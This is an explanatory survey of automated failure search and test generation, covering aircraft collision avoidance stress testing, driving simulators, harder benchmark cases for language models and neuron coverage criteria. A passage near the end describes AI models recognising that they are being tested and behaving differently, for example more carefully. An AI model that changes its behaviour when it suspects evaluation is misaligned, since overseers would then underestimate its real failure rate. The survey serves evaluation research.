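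Tree search builds a sequence of disturbances step by step and reuses the beginnings of earlier runs. One version, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target state, finds the closest state the simulation has already reached, and tries disturbances that lead from there towards the target. It needs access to the simulator's state and a sensible measure of distance between states. Tree searches also need to replay earlier steps exactly, and a long run may require an impractically large tree.

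Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, trains a second policy as an adversary that observes the simulation and picks the next disturbance. Because the adversary learns a rule for choosing disturbances, it can handle long runs and chance events. Most algorithms need only a simulator that can restart and step forward. But Corso and colleagues warn that the approach may need many runs and that training can be brittle. It also makes little progress when failures are so rare that the adversary almost never gets a reward for causing one.

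### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It does this because engineers learn little from unlikely failures, such as a driving policy crashing when another car swerves into it at the last moment.

One approach treats the search as a decision process. At each step, an adversary chooses a disturbance x, and the simulator moves from its current state s to the next one. The system under test reacts as it normally would. The run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out.

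The search also needs a disturbance model, p(x | s), which gives the probability density of each disturbance in each state. Engineers can build it from data or expert knowledge. The density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities of its steps, and the adversary searches for the sequence with the highest density that ends in failure.

The adversary's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), which is lower for unlikely disturbances.
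- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance, d.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant, R_E, which is zero or more.

Adding the logarithms of the densities gives the logarithm of their product. With R_E = 0, a failure carries no penalty, so the total reward of a failing run is its log-density. A more violent collision earns no extra reward, so once the search has found a failure, it can improve its reward only by finding a more likely one.

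For example, suppose the disturbances are errors in the car's estimate of the pedestrian's distance, one per step, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The most likely error is zero, and an error of z standard deviations has a log-density of −z²/2 relative to it. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian after either one error of 4 standard deviations or three errors of 2, with all other errors at zero:

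- One error of 4: −4²/2 = −8
- Three errors of 2: 3 × (−2²/2) = −6

The sequence with three smaller errors is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so it gets the higher reward. If ten errors of 1 standard deviation also caused a collision, they would score −5, more than either sequence. An engineer who tested only for large sensor errors would miss these failures. But these figures compare exact sequences. If many different sequences lead to one kind of failure, it may be the most common kind even if each sequence is unlikely.

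The miss distance must also be on a suitable scale. If d is in metres, a run with no errors that stops 0.6 metres short of the pedestrian scores −0.6, which is higher than the score of either collision. If d is in centimetres, the same run scores −60 and the collisions score higher. Lee and colleagues therefore require a sufficiently large difference between R_E and −d.

### Testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

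Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. The adversary therefore chose a random seed at each step, and the simulator used the seed to draw a disturbance. Replaying the same seeds from the beginning returned a run to an earlier point.

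The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, choose among the seeds already tried at each point. Pick the one with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the seed's average reward, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours neglected seeds.
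2. Add new seeds as visits accumulate. The limit was 0.5 · N^0.85, or about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. At a point the search has not reached before, finish the run with random seeds, which draw disturbances at their natural frequencies.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and save the run if it is the best so far.

A failure was a near collision, in which two aircraft broke the same separation rule. Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a model based on American radar data, favouring starting positions likely to lead to a near collision. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following instructions from ACAS X. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones.

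The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters, using 2,000 runs for each. In another 100 encounters, with three aircraft, it found them in 25, using 1,000 runs for each. These shares are not failure rates, because the starting positions were unusually dangerous and the adversary chose the disturbances. For the other encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time as the search.

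Some failures pointed to specific weaknesses. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued an instruction but before the pilot responded, so the instruction sent the aircraft back towards each other. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, so in some three-aircraft encounters all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X told them all to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search can find real design flaws.

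Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They ran both systems on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten highest-reward runs from each of 2,700 encounters. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained near collisions, all from ten encounters. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 near collisions from 22 encounters. The difference agrees with random simulations that found ACAS X safer overall, but developers can use the 28 cases to see where ACAS X does worse. In some of them, TCAS avoided the near collision by issuing its instructions earlier.

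### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

A miss distance isn't always available. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents for which the tester knew only whether each run had failed. One was a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 runs. A batch of 1,000 random runs would have less than a 1% chance of including a fall, so the cross-entropy method would have almost nothing to learn from.

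The researchers instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. For each training episode, they recorded the starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage. To test the final agent, they drew a set of starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

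The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the starting conditions well. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting conditions x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples of failure for learning g. A wrong estimate of h for the final agent would multiply all the predictions for that agent by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

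Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a simulated car around a track, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The results for the median agent were:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
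| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including training it | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The time savings are smaller, 27 and 61 times, because training the predictor takes a few minutes for driving and over an hour for the humanoid. The predictor would be more useful in tests with real robots, where each run costs much more. The same researchers also used it to estimate failure rates through importance sampling, which corrects for testing hard cases too often.

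The method depends on earlier agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If a policy starts braking late on wet roads only near the end of training, the predictor's training data will include few such failures, if any, and it may rank wet roads as safe. Learning a general pattern from old failures still worked better than repeating them. For the humanoid, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused falls during training took a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starting conditions but still fell from others.

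Uesato and colleagues avoid the distortion that *DreamTest* identified because they run every selected case on the final agent. The earlier agents influence only the choice of cases.

### Local optima

A search can get stuck on a scene that is harder than all its neighbours but still safe. Suppose the smallest gap in light fog is 60 centimetres, at a step-out time of 2.9 seconds, and every small change to the scene widens it. A search that accepts only changes that narrow the gap will stay there and never reach the collisions in dense fog.

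Simulated annealing can escape a local minimum by sometimes accepting a worse scene. If a change increases the quantity being minimised by Δ, the program accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it accept worse scenes less often. For example, if the program is minimising a gap and β = 2 per metre, it accepts a scene with a gap half a metre larger about 37% of the time. Testers can also use a version of Bayesian optimisation, described by Corso and colleagues, that uses one model to choose a promising region and another to search within it, and moves to a new region when the results stop improving.

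A learned predictor creates a similar problem, because its highest score may be a mistake. This is one reason Uesato and colleagues drew a new set of starting conditions for each test and ran the one with the highest predicted probability of failure in that set, instead of always running the highest-scoring case overall.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search can also find failures that depend on inaccuracies in the simulator. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. In reality, ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes such mistakes less likely. The simulator left out the effect of these warnings, so these failures are rarer than the disturbance model implied.

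Running each scene in several detailed simulators can filter out failures that occur in only one, but this multiplies the computing time. Simple simulators are faster but less reliable. *SimFusion* compared simple and detailed simulators on three driving tests: emergency braking for a pedestrian, another car cutting in, and a lane change. The simple simulators gave the driving system the exact positions of other road users and used simplified physics. In 592 scenes, the two kinds of simulator agreed on whether the system failed in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. A search in the simple simulator would therefore waste time on the failures that occurred only there and miss those that occurred only in the detailed one.

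*SimFusion* trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict whether the simulators will agree about a new scene. If the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the program uses the simple simulator, and otherwise the detailed one. This is easier than predicting how the driving system itself will behave, which an alternative method, surrogate-assisted search, tries to do in order to skip some runs altogether. Each method ran six searches per test, and the table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed:

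| Test | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, *SimFusion* found 2.1 times as many failures as searching only in the detailed simulator, and used 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing between the simulators at random also worked fairly well. On the lane change, *SimFusion* found 22% more failures than random choice, which implies that random choice found about 36, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding a fast simulator, and a smaller part from predicting when to trust it.

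A pass in the simple simulator was also weak evidence of safety. When the researchers reran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency braking scenes and 16% of the lane changes failed. Detailed simulators also have faults, and some give different results for the same scene, so a failure confirmed in one is weaker evidence than a failure on a test track.

### Many copies of one failure

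A search can find many failures without finding many different problems. *SimFusion* measures variety by describing each failure with features such as the smallest distance to another road user and the car's speed, then grouping similar failures into clusters. In the emergency braking test, surrogate-assisted search found more than twice as many failures as search with the detailed simulator alone, but its failures fell into only 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator and 94% for *SimFusion*.

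The failures that *SimFusion* found were the least evenly spread of the four methods, with an evenness score of 43 out of 100 compared with 91 for surrogate-assisted search. It found most of the known kinds of failure but returned many examples of a few of them. These kinds are clusters of the failures that the four methods found, so a kind that all four missed would not lower any method's score.

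Testers can encourage variety by starting from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100 encounters. They can also reward distance from earlier tests, as *FATE-VLA* does. Rejecting exact duplicates doesn't ensure variety, because a tiny change in fog density can produce a new scene with the same collision.

### Balancing damage against realism

The most damaging inputs are often the least realistic, so Arif and colleagues designed TESTNAV to search for alterations that reduce a model's performance but keep the inputs similar to the originals. For photographs, they combined speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at one of six levels including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

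TESTNAV treats damage and similarity as separate goals. One combination dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose three combinations have damage and similarity scores of (0.7, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5). The second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other. The undominated combinations form the Pareto front, which gives the tester a range of trade-offs to inspect. TESTNAV looks for the front with an evolutionary search. When choosing between combinations of equal rank, it keeps those with the fewest close neighbours in damage and similarity, so that the results don't bunch together.

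Arif and colleagues tested TESTNAV on photographs, pairs of questions and two sets of programming problems, with two measures of similarity for each. They ran all 1,296 combinations in advance to find the true fronts. They scored each search by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the course of the search. A random order scores about 0.5. TESTNAV scored between 0.65 and 0.73, while a search for damage alone scored between 0.19 and 0.38, worse than random.

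This is good evidence for including realism, but the evidence for Pareto search is mixed. Simpler searches that maximised the lower of the two scores did better than TESTNAV in five of the eight comparisons, and Arif and colleagues had tuned TESTNAV's settings on the same four benchmarks. Finding the complete Pareto front still required testing between 36% and 89% of all combinations, so it sometimes saved little compared with testing them all.

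The front also depends on how the tester measures similarity. For photographs, two measures each produced a front of 27 combinations. When the measure compared the structure of each altered picture with that of its original, nine combinations used a single alteration and four used three. When it compared the altered pictures as a set with the originals as a set, four combinations used a single alteration and fourteen used three. Neither measure shows whether a person would still give an altered picture the same label.

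## Generating harder test cases for language models

Changing one word in a question can change its correct answer, whereas slightly blurring a picture rarely changes what it shows. Text is also discrete. A tester can raise fog density in small steps, such as from 0.70 to 0.75, but there is no intermediate step between the words "2018" and "2019", and most random changes to a sentence produce nonsense. Testers therefore usually have a second language model propose the changes. This model can add a row to a table or rewrite a clause in a contract and keep the result readable, but it can also change the meaning by accident.

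### How a harder question can become a wrong one

Suppose a test case contains this table, from a company whose fiscal year ends on 30 June:

| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 500 | 550 | 594 |

A test question is about the percentage growth in revenue from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2018, and its stored answer is 10%. A model rewrites the question to make the dates less direct. If the new wording is growth "in the year to June 2018", the question is harder and the answer is still 10%. If the new wording is growth "in the year that began in July 2018", the question is about fiscal 2019, and the correct answer is 8%, not the stored 10%.

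The grader's reference answer is still 10%, so it marks a correct answer of 8% as wrong. If the tested model answers both versions correctly nine times out of ten, its measured accuracy falls from 90% to nearly zero. Few valid changes would cause such a large drop, so a search that keeps the lowest-scoring cases will tend to keep the invalid one. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a changed fiscal period as an example of this problem.

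### Searching the Internet for hard topics

Instead of rewriting text, testers can look for text that is already hard. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) does this for machine translation and factual questions. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying slot machine by playing many of them. Each topic is a machine, and each play means drawing one text from the topic and measuring how badly models handle it.

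For translation, the search works as follows:

1. A language model divides five broad subjects, such as law and business, into narrower and narrower topics, until there are about 3,000.
2. To sample a topic, a model searches Google and extracts a passage of 20 to 40 words, along with its web address.
3. Three systems (Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3) translate the passage from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian.
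4. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each translation from 0 to 100. The passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average grade.
5. With probability ε, the program next samples a topic it has not tried. Otherwise, it samples the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to a limit per topic.

Drawing 25 passages from every topic would take about 75,000 samples. The search found ten topics almost as hard as the true top ten after 4,500 samples, or 6% of that total. With ε at 0.7, about 3,150 of the 4,500 samples would go to new topics, which is enough to try nearly every topic once. The search saves samples by returning only to topics where the first result looked bad. For factual questions, it needed about 10% of the possible samples.

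The five hardest translation topics all concerned law, and the hardest, the difference between prison and jail, had a difficulty of 39.5. The hardest part of the established WMT translation tests scored 17.3, although its passages were about five times as long. In a sample of 250 hard passages, 48% of the translation errors involved terminology, 42% involved accuracy, and 5% involved fluency.

Random sampling did much worse than the bandit search and overestimated the difficulty of its top topics. After 6,000 random samples, the ten topics that looked hardest had an average estimated difficulty of 35.8 but a true difficulty of 16.6, because many had reached the top by luck after very few samples. The bandit search repeatedly sampled its leading topics, and its estimate and the true value were both 24.0.

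The translation test has no answer key, so its validity depends on the grader. For factual questions, a model writes both the question and the reference answer from a search result. The researchers removed subject areas containing questions that made no sense without the search result, but an error on a web page could still end up in the answer key.

### Rewriting cases under checks

HARDEN starts from a case with a known answer and changes only the input. Kumaran and colleagues applied it to 200 cases from each of three benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the changes, and tested three sizes of Qwen3.5. FinQA requires calculations from financial reports. PubMedQA involves judging whether a medical abstract supports a conclusion, and ContractNLI involves judging whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

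1. Before the search, a model studies the cases and lists about ten realistic ways to make them harder, such as adding similar rows to a table or moving a fact into a footnote.
2. In each generation, the rewriting model produces 11 variants of the current case, each using one of these methods.
3. A correctness check lists the information needed to reach the stored answer, including exactly what the question asks for, and rejects variants that have lost any of it.
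4. A realism check compares each remaining variant with a description of real documents from the field. Both checks take a majority vote of three model calls.
5. The tested model answers each surviving variant ten times. The program keeps the five cases with the lowest accuracy and rewrites the hardest one in the next generation.
6. After four generations, the program returns the hardest variant, or the original case if no valid variant was harder.

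In one ContractNLI case, the rewriting model added a ceremonial opening and closing formalities to a confidentiality agreement. The operative clauses and the correct answer stayed the same, but the largest Qwen model went from answering correctly ten times out of ten to three times out of ten.

The table shows average accuracy across the three models. The single rewrites used the same rewriting model and checks, but with only one attempt per case and no information about how the tested model performed on it.

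| Benchmark | Original | Single rewrite | Single rewrite with web search | HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| ContractNLI | 71.6% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 56.0% |

HARDEN reduced accuracy by an average of 22.7 percentage points compared with the original cases. (The paper's abstract gives this as the difference from the single rewrites, but that difference is between 23 and 24 points.) The single rewrites barely changed accuracy on two benchmarks and made PubMedQA easier. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from trying variants on the tested model and keeping the ones that work, rather than from simply asking a capable model for a harder question.

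Some of the fall could be luck, because choosing the lowest of many noisy scores tends to pick a variant that scored low by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 44 variants correctly. With ten answers per variant, there is an 88% chance that at least one variant scores 40% or less. Testers can remove this effect by scoring the chosen variant again on new answers.

### How well the checks preserve the answer

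HARDEN's results depend on its correctness check, and there is limited evidence that the check works. In one study, people with finance or healthcare jobs judged 40 rewritten cases. They accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected. Either the check was too strict or the participants missed errors.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested the check on 21 pairs of FinQA cases for which the co-authors agreed on the correct verdict. It rejected 15 of the 17 invalid cases and accepted three of the four valid ones. One of the two invalid cases it accepted had a shifted time period in a financial table, the same kind of error as in the fiscal year example. All three votes were wrong in both of these invalid cases, so more votes from the same model would probably not have helped.

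The check missed two of 17 invalid cases, and a search gives it many more chances to fail. If ten of a case's 44 variants are invalid and the check misses each with probability 2/17, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. An invalid variant that gets through is also likely to have a very low score, so the search will probably select it. The same model writes and checks the variants, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

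HARDEN also rejects any variant that the model gets wrong all ten times, in case the rewrite has made the task impossible. This would catch the changed fiscal year if the model answered 8% every time, but not if it answered 10% once by mistake. The rule also removes valid variants that the model gets wrong every time.

### Composing cases near the point of even odds

Wang and colleagues developed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for test cases that a model passes about half the time. It builds each case by adding up to three constraints to a plain request to make it harder. For example, it might take a request for a product description and require exactly three paragraphs and no commas. With 83 possible constraints, there are about 92,000 ways to choose three for a single request.

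The search repeats these steps:

1. Choose a plain request, favouring those that have produced cases near 50% before.
2. Choose how many additions to use. If recent cases were too easy, larger numbers become more likely, and if they were too hard, smaller ones do.
3. Choose compatible additions and combine them with the request.
4. Run the model several times and estimate its pass rate, p̂.
5. Give the case a score of 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, and use the score to guide later choices.

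A pass rate of 50% scores 1, a pass rate of 70% scores 0.6, and a case that the model always passes or always fails scores 0. The search is therefore not rewarded for finding impossible combinations, such as a one-word answer of at least 300 words.

For constrained instructions, each constraint comes with a program that checks it, so adding a rule against commas also adds a check for commas. This avoids the stale answers that are a risk in HARDEN, although the programs can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues found three bugs when they compared an early version of their own checking code with the original programs. The method also covers refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look suspicious, and keeping to a correct answer when a user pushes back. In those tests, a language model writes the combined request and another model call judges the response.

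The researchers ran the search on nine models, then placed the resulting cases on a common difficulty scale using item response theory. If the search had worked perfectly, the predicted pass rate for each model on its own cases would have averaged 50%. In 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category, the average was between 40% and 60%. The worst average was 83%, for a small model on refusing harmful requests.

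New models first take a short adaptive test using existing cases. The search adds new cases only if the model's ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models. Before adding cases, the short test and the full set of existing cases sometimes gave very different estimates of a model's ability. For one model's refusal of harmful requests, the estimates were 4.91 and 3.60, but they were 3.12 and 3.28 after the researchers added 47 new cases to both. The gap narrowed in five of the six completed tests, though in one of them only from 0.57 to 0.54.

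### Difficulty on other models

A search guided by one model's results may find failures that are peculiar to that model. To measure how common this is, Khairy and colleagues took 1,047 questions that had caused failures in three AI meeting assistants and put them to five models. All five failed on 124 of the questions, or 11.8%. Failures found on the strongest GPT model recurred on the two weaker GPT models 51% to 54% of the time, while failures found on the weaker two recurred on the strongest 17% to 20% of the time.

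Difficulty seems to transfer better for broad topics than for individual questions. In Xu and colleagues' study, the ten hardest topics for Gemini had an average difficulty rank of 10 for Google Translate and 31 for Gemma, out of about 3,000 topics. A perfect match would give 5.5. Transfer between languages was weaker, but even in the worst case, from German to Chinese, the average rank was 345, well within the hardest fifth. Wang and colleagues also found evidence of transfer. When they estimated the difficulty of each model's cases using only the other eight models, stronger models still tended to have harder cases, with rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.97.

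HARDEN's results show that each Qwen model struggles with cases chosen against it, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't measure whether those cases are also hard for other models. This may not matter to developers who want to fix one model, but comparing two models on cases selected against only one of them is unfair to that one. A fairer comparison runs a separate search against each model with the same budget, as Khairy and colleagues did. They found failures in 5.2% of tests for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

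### Errors by the judging model

If a language model grades the answers, a search for low grades will also find the grader's mistakes. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this by measuring translation quality with both the Gemini grader and MetricX, a separate model trained to score translations. The table shows the difficulty of the topics found, according to each measure. The measures use different scales, so only changes within a column are comparable.

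| Measure guiding the search | Samples | MetricX difficulty | Gemini difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 2,000 | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| MetricX | 20,000 | 20.1 | 5.7 |
| Gemini | 2,000 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini | 20,000 | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| Average of both | 20,000 | 15.3 | 18.0 |

As the search guided by MetricX continued, its topics became harder according to MetricX but slightly easier according to Gemini, so the search was probably finding texts that MetricX scores badly regardless of translation quality. The search guided by Gemini found topics that were harder on both measures, which is some evidence that they really were harder.

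If the search uses an average of different measures, it gains less from the errors of any one. Testers can also leave one measure out of the search and stop when that measure no longer improves. When Gemini guided the search, the MetricX score stopped rising at about 6,000 samples. The Gemini difficulty had already reached 23.2 by then, so stopping there would have lost little difficulty. Neither method helps with errors that the measures share.

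Khairy and colleagues also show the judge only the meeting transcript, the question and the answer, so the weakness the search is looking for can't influence the verdict. But the search can still learn where the judge tends to be wrong. On a separate set of answers, 85% of those the judge marked as failures were also failures according to three other model judges. That set included many deliberately weakened answers, and the share could be lower where failures are rare. Suppose ten out of 200 answers are bad, and the judge catches eight of them but also rejects 2% of the good ones, or about four. A third of its reported failures would then be false. People should therefore check at least a random sample of the reported failures before anyone relies on the total.

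### When a model recognises a test

A model may also notice that a generated case is artificial and behave differently. Some models write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. Such changes in behavior probably matter little in translation tests, but they matter a great deal in safety tests, which examine how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. In Anthropic's automated auditing tool Petri, one model plays the users and software tools that another model encounters, and an implausible detail in the invented situation can reveal the test.

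Test results can be misleading when a model recognizes signs of a test. If it behaves more carefully in response, the tester will underestimate how often it fails in use. If it treats an obviously invented situation as fiction and goes along with it, the tester may count failures that would never happen with a real user. An adaptive search can make the second problem worse, because it will return to the kinds of situation that produced those failures.

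Realism checks may reduce this problem, but they are hard to validate. For FinQA, HARDEN's check requires features of real financial reports, such as authentic number formats and a table with at least eight labelled rows. It accepted 90% of the real cases and none of the 20 written by GPT-3.5, an old and much weaker model. People called 60% of each group realistic, so their judgements could not confirm the check's results. On PubMedQA, the check accepted 90% of the GPT-3.5 cases, while people accepted 60%.

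Realistic content can also appear in an unrealistic prompt. In the ContractNLI test, the prompt around the contract requires the model to end with a line giving one of three labels, which few lawyers would ask for. Khairy and colleagues check whether each question is realistic as well as whether it can be answered from the meeting transcript. They reject questions that sound like exam questions, contain several conditions or call for speculation, because someone who had attended the meeting would be unlikely to ask them.

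Testers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing how it behaves on generated cases and on real requests of the same kind and difficulty. They can also report results separately for runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The other runs may still be affected, since a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them.

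## Measuring coverage of a neural network and of its input space

A search guided by a hardness score can return hundreds of failures and still leave whole kinds of input untried. In an ordinary program, code coverage would reveal some of these gaps by showing which lines no test had run. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the same lines run for a picture of a pedestrian as for a picture of a road sign. In both cases the code multiplies numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to each sum.

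*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with the share of neurons activated. In most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. In a second test, ten random inputs were run on each of 15 networks, and a neuron counted as active if its output exceeded 0.75. Code coverage was 100% for every network, while the share of active neurons ranged from 0.3% in a large photograph classifier to 33.1% in a small digit classifier.

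### Counting active neurons

That share is neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion designed for neural networks. If a network has N neurons and t is the threshold, the neuron coverage of a test set is:

NC = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / N

Suppose a layer has six neurons, and two tests produce these outputs:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
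| Test A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

A coverage figure means little unless the threshold is also given. With a threshold of 0, the tests activate neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, they activate only neuron 1, so coverage is 1/6, or 17%.

Neuron coverage reflects some differences between inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each picture activated about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two pictures of different digits shared 46. But the coverage that a good test set reaches varies from network to network. The standard set of 10,000 test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, while the test set for three detectors of malicious PDF files covered 100%. Someone testing the PDF detectors would therefore have had no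 uncovered neurons left to target, even if the detectors still had faults.

### Searching for disagreement and new neurons

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to guide a search. Their tool, DeepXplore, relies on differential testing, so it needs several networks trained for the same task. It works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class, c.
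2. Pick one network, j, at random, and a neuron, n, that no test has activated yet.
3. Change the input by gradient ascent to increase the objective below.
4. Restrict each change to keep the input realistic, for example by only brightening or darkening the whole picture.
5. When network j disagrees with the others, save the input, record which neurons it activated and move on to another starting input. Stop when neuron coverage reaches a target.

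The objective is:

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · a_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over every network except j, and a_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third activates the new neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. For example, if two networks both give "car" a probability of 0.9 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms sum to 0. If darkening the picture lowers the probability to 0.8 for the other network and 0.3 for network j, those terms sum to 0.5.

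From 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left, but when the picture was slightly darker, it steered to the right, into a guardrail. The method depends on the networks differing enough. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by only one example, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

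The benefit of the coverage term is less clear. In three experiments on digits, adding it raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The average distance between the new pictures and their starting pictures rose by 7% to 30%, which Pei and colleagues interpreted as greater diversity. But this average measures only how far each picture moved, so a hundred pictures that all moved in the same direction could score as high as a hundred that moved in different directions.

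### Finer measures of neuron outputs

Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.01 and an output of 0.7 alike if the threshold is 0. Later criteria first record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, then check where the test outputs fall in relation to that range. Another compares each neuron with the rest of its layer. The table applies them to the six-neuron example, supposing that every neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 0.8:

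| Criterion | What the tester counts | Divided by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | Sections reached, after cutting each neuron's training range into k equal sections | kN | 9/24 (k = 4) |
| Boundary | Regions reached above or below the training ranges | 2N | 1/12 |
| Strong activation | Neurons that exceed their highest training output | N | 1/6 |
| Top-k | Neurons among the k highest in their layer on at least one test | N | 2/6 (k = 1) |

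For instance, neuron 1 outputs 0.9 on test A, which is above its training range. This output counts towards boundary and strong-activation coverage but falls in none of the four sections.

A tester would use k-multisection coverage to check that the tests exercise each neuron's ordinary range, and boundary or strong-activation coverage to look for unusual inputs. Some of these goals are impossible to reach. Many networks use neurons whose output is never negative, and if such a neuron's lowest training output was 0, no test can go below it. Boundary coverage in the example can therefore never exceed 50%.

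### Testing the effect of one neuron on another

All of these criteria treat neurons separately. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter criterion from aviation software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, in the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", if b is 1 and c is 5, changing a from 4 to 3 changes the outcome from true to false. The other two conditions stay the same, so the first must have caused the change.

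The neural-network version replaces conditions and decisions with neurons in neighbouring layers. A neuron is on if the weighted sum it receives is zero or more, and off if the sum is negative. Two tests cover the pair (i, j), where j is in the layer after i, if:

- neuron i switches on or off between the tests,
- no other neuron in i's layer switches, and
- neuron j switches.

Sign-sign coverage is the fraction of all such pairs that are covered. Sun and colleagues defined three variants that replace one or both switches with a large change in value. In sign-value coverage, i switches and j changes greatly without switching. In value-sign coverage, i changes in value, nothing in its layer switches, and j switches. In value-value coverage, both neurons change in value, and neither j nor any neuron in i's layer switches.

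These criteria don't isolate causes as well as MC/DC does. In Sun and colleagues' example of sign-sign coverage, the outputs (v₁, v₂, v₃) of three neurons change from (0.4, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) between two tests. A neuron in the next layer receives 2v₁ − 7v₂ + v₃, so its sum falls from 0.8 to −14 and it switches off. Of the three earlier neurons, only the first switched, because the second neuron's sum rose from 0 to 2 and a sum of zero counts as on. The tests therefore cover the pair made up of the first neuron and the later one. But the whole −14 came from the second neuron. If only the first had changed, the later neuron's sum would have been 0 and it would have stayed on.

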